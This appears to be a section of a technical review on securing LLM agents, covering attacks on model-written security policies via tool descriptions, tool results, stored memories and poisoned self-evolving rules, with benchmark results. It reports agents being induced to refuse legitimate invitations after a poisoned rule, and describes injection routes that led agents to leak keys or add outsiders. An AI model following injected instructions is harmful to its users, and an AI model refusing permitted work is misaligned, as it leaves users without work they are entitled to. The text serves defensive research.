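An attacker who can't get a harmful call past the enforcer may try to change the rules instead. Tiffany and colleagues concede that a policy under an adversary's control is no better than no policy. Critics of generated policies object that the user has to trust the model that writes the rules, although it has the same weaknesses as the model it is supposed to restrain. Defenders reply that developers can contain the danger, either by keeping outside text away from the policy generator or by having ordinary code check each change it makes.

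### What has to be trusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states the critics' case in terms of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a system to be secure. For an agent, that includes the operating system, the sandbox, the enforcer and the policy. It excludes the agent's model, which designers should treat as an operating system treats an unknown program that might do anything. If a language model writes the policy, designers have put a language model back into the trusted computing base.

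Security engineers accept some components that can fail. An attacker could guess an encryption key, for example, but cryptographers can put an upper limit on the probability, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. Nobody can do this for a policy generator, because there is no exact statement of which calls it should allow after which events, so its output can't be proved correct.

The paper's preferred solution is to pair the generator with a verifier. A formal policy is correct when it agrees with the plain-language request on every call, in every situation the agent can reach. No program can check this directly because the request is often ambiguous, and a model that judged the agreement could also be wrong. The paper suggests more modest goals, such as fixing the meaning of words like "sensitive" in advance or proving a limit on how far the policy can depart from the request.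 It treats these as open research problems.

Tiffany and colleagues rely on isolating the policy generator, which they compare to an old programming practice. A program reads its trusted command-line arguments, works out which privileges it needs and gives up the rest before it starts reading network traffic. An attack in that traffic then comes too late to change the privileges. Isolation is a good answer to the worry about attackers, but it doesn't meet the demand for proof, since an isolated generator can still misread the request.

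The isolation also has to cover the model itself. Sapien's threat model includes an attacker who has altered the weights of the agent's model, but it assumes that the policy generator is sound. In Sapien's tests, the same model ran the agent and wrote the policies. A company worried about altered weights would need a different model to write the policies.

People who write policies are also part of the trusted base, and they make mistakes without an attacker's help. In one of the paper's cases, Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could contact unknown servers, but its developers had exempted one that could also send data out. An injected instruction could use that command to leak a programmer's secret keys. However, developers can correct a fixed list once for everybody, whereas a generator may make a new mistake on the next request.

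### Requests that point to a document

When a user writes "do the tasks on my TODO list", the policy may have to depend on text that someone else wrote. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user chose the source. They add that an attacker who can edit the list can just add a task and doesn't need a hidden instruction.

Whether an attacker can influence the policy then depends on who can edit the document. A private list is close to the user's own words, but a shared page or a letter from a landlord is not. The user may also have meant to let the document decide only some things. Someone who tells an agent to follow a landlord's notice expects it to change the amount of rent, but not who receives the money.

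Sapien's prototype fills each gap in a policy only once, so a page can't keep adding permissions. But the original request doesn't limit what the new rules may allow. In Progent, the same TODO list would lead to a policy expansion, which the user can refuse. CapLite blocks this route completely, since nothing the agent reads can add to its list of write actions, but it can't carry out a list of tasks that the request doesn't specify.

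*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points to a similar problem in browsers, which can run code that a page loads from another site in a frame with fewer rights than the page itself. A policy generator could similarly decide, before the agent opens the document, what tasks from that document may never include. For the landlord's notice, it could rule out any new recipient. Progent's fixed policies already offer a cruder version of this, because no model-written rule can override an explicit prohibition in them.

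### Tool descriptions

Isolation can't exclude tool descriptions, because the generator needs them to write rules. Sapien assumes that tools behave as their documentation says. Conseca and Progent also give tool descriptions to a model. Systems without a policy generator are exposed too. CapLite classifies tools using word lists, so it would label a destructive tool read-only if the provider used harmless verbs in both its name and its description.

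A malicious tool description can affect the policy for every task, including those that don't need the tool, whereas a malicious email affects only the tasks in which the agent reads it. The agent usually reads the same tool description, so one text could mislead both the agent and the model that writes its policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work showing that attackers can get past both a model and its guard by preparing a separate attack for each.

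*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran real tools over the Model Context Protocol, with 65 user tasks, 405 attack tools and 2,000 attack cases. When a tool's description contained a harmful instruction, ten models followed it 20.2% of the time on average. The rate was 0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

A model's resistance to injections in tool responses was a poor predictor of its resistance to injections in tool descriptions. GPT-5 followed 48.9% of the malicious instructions in descriptions, but less than 2% in each of two tests that placed them in a malicious tool's response. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, following 2.6% of the instructions in descriptions and at least 64.9% of those in responses. A developer therefore can't infer from a good AgentDojo score, which concerns tool results, that a model will resist malicious instructions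 in documentation.

The most successful single attack in Zhang and colleagues' tests used a tool's argument list to request information the tool didn't need, and agents supplied it 76.5% of the time. A policy generator that copied the argument list without checking what each argument was for would permit this leak.

In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates with different attacks. They ran 32 cases five times on each of eight models, then inspected the sandbox for damage, such as altered files. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. Every model also completed more than 90% of the users' requests, so users would often have had no reason to suspect an attack.

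Attacks succeeded 95.2% of the time when they changed an existing tool's description and 82.8% of the time when they added a new tool. A filter meant to catch malicious text lowered the success rate only to 84.4% for GPT-4o, and the rate rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude models sometimes refused to use the tool, and both Claude and DeepSeek models sometimes tried to undo the damage after causing it. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

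Neither benchmark tested a policy generator. A generator can't run the harmful command itself and is usually instructed to keep access to a minimum, so it might deny a weather tool permission to read private keys because the tool has no need for them. But it might also accept a claim in the tool's description that the keys are needed, and grant permission. The closest evidence is Progent's remaining failures on ASB, but the attackers' tools there mostly imitated useful ones instead of using their descriptions to try to direct the generator.

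Developers can limit the damage without relying on the model's judgement. They can store a reviewed copy of each tool description and give the generator only that copy until someone approves a change. This would address the changed descriptions that Liu and colleagues found so effective. A digital signature helps less because it shows who wrote a description but not whether the description is true. If a tool's code is malicious, a container such as AgentBound's can restrict which files and sites the code reaches, whatever the policy allows the agent to call.

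### Tool results that change the policy

Progent's updater reads tool results, so an email that reaches the agent can also reach the model that revises its rules. Shi and colleagues tested this with three attacks by attackers who knew about the updater. Two used prepared text aimed at policy updates, and the third used AgentVigil, which automatically searches for injections that work. Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically, as in their main tests, and report that attacks succeeded only marginally more often than before.

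The result therefore shows that the models resisted these three attacks, but it doesn't test monotonic confinement. An attack also had to get the updater to grant the permission and the agent to use it, and text that persuades one model may distract the other.

Stronger attackers could search for longer and tune their text to both models. AgentVigil works without access to a model's internals, but an attacker would have that access if the developer used an open model. Shi and colleagues also chose the attacks used to test their own system, and Shi helped develop AgentVigil. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how defences that rely on a model to recognise injected instructions repeatedly fail once attackers adapt to them. The failure of three attack strategies is weak evidence that Progent's updater would be an exception.

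Attackers can also try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, which is Progent's average rate for ordinary injections under automatic approval, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and Progent's rate is averaged over different tasks. But a low average rate protects users much less when an attacker can easily send another email.

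Refusing every expansion would prevent a manipulated updater from loosening the policy, but it could block legitimate work. As a compromise, Progent lets users automatically approve expansions for chosen tools, such as those that read only trusted local data. This reduces the number of approval prompts, but attackers could exploit it if one of the local files came from outside, for example as a download.

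### One attack, then a rule against invitations

Some defences write permanent rules after an attack, to stop the same attack from working again. In SED (Self-Evolving Defense), a model judges after each task whether the agent did something harmful. If so, a model writes a general rule, which SED stores. In later tasks, SED retrieves the relevant rules and gives them to the agent as text to follow, with no enforcer applying them.

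Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested whether an attacker could exploit this process in AgentDojo's Slack environment:

1. An injected instruction gets the agent to add an outsider to a private channel.
2. SED's judge correctly marks this as harmful.
3. The model that writes the rules should forbid membership changes that come from untrusted content. Often it treats adding people as unsafe in general.
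4. The user later asks the agent to invite a colleague, and the agent refuses.

The researchers ran five legitimate invitation and membership tasks in each of ten repetitions, with Nemotron, an open model with 30 billion parameters, as the agent. When SED had learned only from an ordinary attack, the agent completed all 50 tasks. After one poisoned episode, the agent completed 18, with at least one failure in every repetition. The poisoning did not affect four unrelated tasks, and the original attack failed in all 60 attempts. SED would therefore have received a perfect score on a security test that measured only attacks.

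The size of the effect varied. In a second batch of ten repetitions, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate tasks instead of 36%. More poisoned episodes didn't make the rule broader. Ordinary use afterwards brought the completion rate back to about 60–65%, but SED never deleted the rule, and the agent still did worse on requests to add several people at once.

The attack works only if the agent obeys the first injection, because otherwise SED has no harmful episode to learn from. In a screening test without SED, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each followed none of 16 injections, eight in Slack and eight in banking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash followed none of 16 in banking, the only setting for which the preprint gives its figures. Nemotron followed 15 of 16 and gpt-oss-120b followed 13. Poisoning also caused refusals with gpt-oss-120b as the agent, but less consistently, because the learned rule was sometimes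 suitably narrow.

Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct attacks, including giving the judge false evidence and trying to get an attacker's instruction into the stored rule, but none worked. The judge accepted none of ten forged reports of harm, and in all three cases where the attacker had spread harm over several innocent-looking steps, it recognised the harm. So the weak point they found was the step that generalises from one real attack to a rule.

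SED can make this mistake even without an attacker. Its judge sometimes marked legitimate actions as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague or summarizing a restricted channel for someone with access to it. A false alarm can produce a lasting rule, just as a real attack can. Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often this happens. It could matter more than the poisoning for an organisation that rarely faces attacks.

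ActGov also drafts its rules from recorded attacks, but its policy doesn't change after deployment. An attack on a running agent can't alter the policy unless someone includes that attack among those used for the next draft.

### Checking a new rule for excessive breadth

Noor and Jiang tested two remedies. For the first, they gave the rule-writing model a similar but legitimate example along with the attack, an idea from an earlier defence called Membrane. The second is an automatic check before SED stores a rule:

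1. A model invents eight legitimate requests of the same type as the harmful action, such as inviting one person or adding a whole group.
2. Code checks whether the rule covers actions such as adding or inviting without considering who asked for them. A model also judges whether the rule would block any of the eight requests.
3. If either test finds the rule too broad, the rule-writing model makes it more specific, with at most two attempts.
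4. SED stores the new version if it still catches the original attack and is no longer too broad. If both attempts fail, SED keeps the most specific version that catches the attack and logs the case.

The table shows the share of legitimate tasks that each agent completed. For gpt-oss-120b, it includes only tasks that the model could reliably do before the poisoning.

| SED after one poisoned episode | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
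|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 52% | 44% |
| Legitimate example added | 82% | 72% |
| Breadth check | 88% | 60% |

The original attack stayed blocked in every case. The differences between the two remedies are too small and inconsistent to show which is better, but the breadth check doesn't need a person to choose an example. It also helped more with requests to add several people. Nemotron completed these in eight of ten repetitions with the breadth check, compared with three of ten with only the one example.

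Of the 25 rules checked, 15 were already specific enough, nine became so, and one remained too broad. Some tasks failed even though the rule contained the right exception, because the agent still refused anything that resembled the attack. An enforcer running a precise rule wouldn't do that, but the exception would have to be something code can test, such as a label showing that the user made the request.

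### Why excessive blocking is a security failure

Computer security traditionally has three goals: keeping data secret, preventing unauthorized changes, and keeping the system available to authorized users. An attacker who makes an agent refuse legitimate work defeats the goal of availability. This can do serious harm if the blocked action is urgent, such as removing a former employee from a private channel or cancelling a fraudulent payment.

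Blocking can also undermine the other two goals later. If a company's agent refuses to invite colleagues, the company may loosen the defence, as Fedora's developers did with SELinux, or start approving every exception. An attack that the policy used to stop may then succeed.

The usual safeguards against an over-permissive policy don't stop an attacker from making the policy too restrictive. If an attacker got Progent's updater to remove the payment tool from the policy for a refund, Progent would apply the change automatically because it narrows the policy, and the user would have to approve restoring the tool. Progent discards the policy after the task, which limits the damage to that task, but SED's rule also affects later tasks. A simple improvement would be to ask the user before removing any permission that the initial policy granted because the request clearly called for it.

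Noor and Jiang cite a similar result from Membrane. When 20% of the experiences Membrane learned from were poisoned, successful attacks rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. That test used harmful chat requests instead of agents with tools.

### Stored settings

An attacker can also influence later policies by changing what the system remembers about the user. ChatGPT's Memories feature stores preferences and facts for use in later conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which text from an untrusted document or website changed these memories through the macOS app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

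A policy generator that treated saved preferences as trusted context would have read the attacker's text before every task, though none was involved here. Conseca's developers determine whether this route exists when they choose what counts as trusted context. Wu and colleagues' permission assistant is exposed in another way, because it uses stored decisions to predict what a user would share. If an attacker could add false decisions to the history, the assistant might start sharing data the user wants to withhold.

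It is safest to keep such settings where no agent tool can write to them. If the agent has to save preferences, the enforcer can treat saving as a tool call and require the user's approval, at least after the agent has read untrusted data. The system can also record where each entry came from and give the policy generator only the entries the user typed. Summer Yue's agent wrote its new rule into its own memory file. This is convenient, but an agent that can save a safety rule there could also save an attacker's exception.

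### Comparing policies with and without the attacker's text

An attack success rate doesn't reveal whether the attacker changed the policy, but researchers could examine the policy directly. They would generate it once from clean inputs and once with the attacker's text in a single place, such as one tool description or one saved preference. If P₀ is the clean policy and P₁ the other, the attacker has gained

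A(P₁) \ A(P₀)

which is the set of calls that only P₁ allows. The user has lost every call that the task needs and that P₀ allows but P₁ blocks. For Progent, a solver can search for gained calls. For Sapien, the researchers would have to search for sequences that reach a listed goal, as Tiffany and colleagues did.

Policies also vary without an attacker, as AC4A's did in Ajar's repeated runs. The researchers would therefore have to generate each clean policy many times and count only changes that exceed this variation. They should also test harmless text of the same length as the attacker's, because any extra text might make a model write a worse policy.

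People who didn't build the system should write the attacks. They should know the system's instructions and have enough time to adapt their attacks, and the results should show how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts. Tests of policy updates would compare automatic approval, automatic refusal and decisions by real users who don't know which requests come from an attacker. Automatic approval would measure how well the updater resists manipulation, and the other two settings would show how much protection the approval step adds.

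For learned rules and stored settings, the test would have to continue through weeks of ordinary tasks after the attack. It should include a control group of unattacked agents to provide the missing estimate of how often a defence like SED learns a harmful rule from its own false alarms. The most urgent experiment is much smaller, and would run the malicious tool descriptions from the two existing benchmarks through the policy generators of Sapien, Conseca and Progent. It would show whether isolating a generator from emails and web pages is enough when the attacker writes the tool description.
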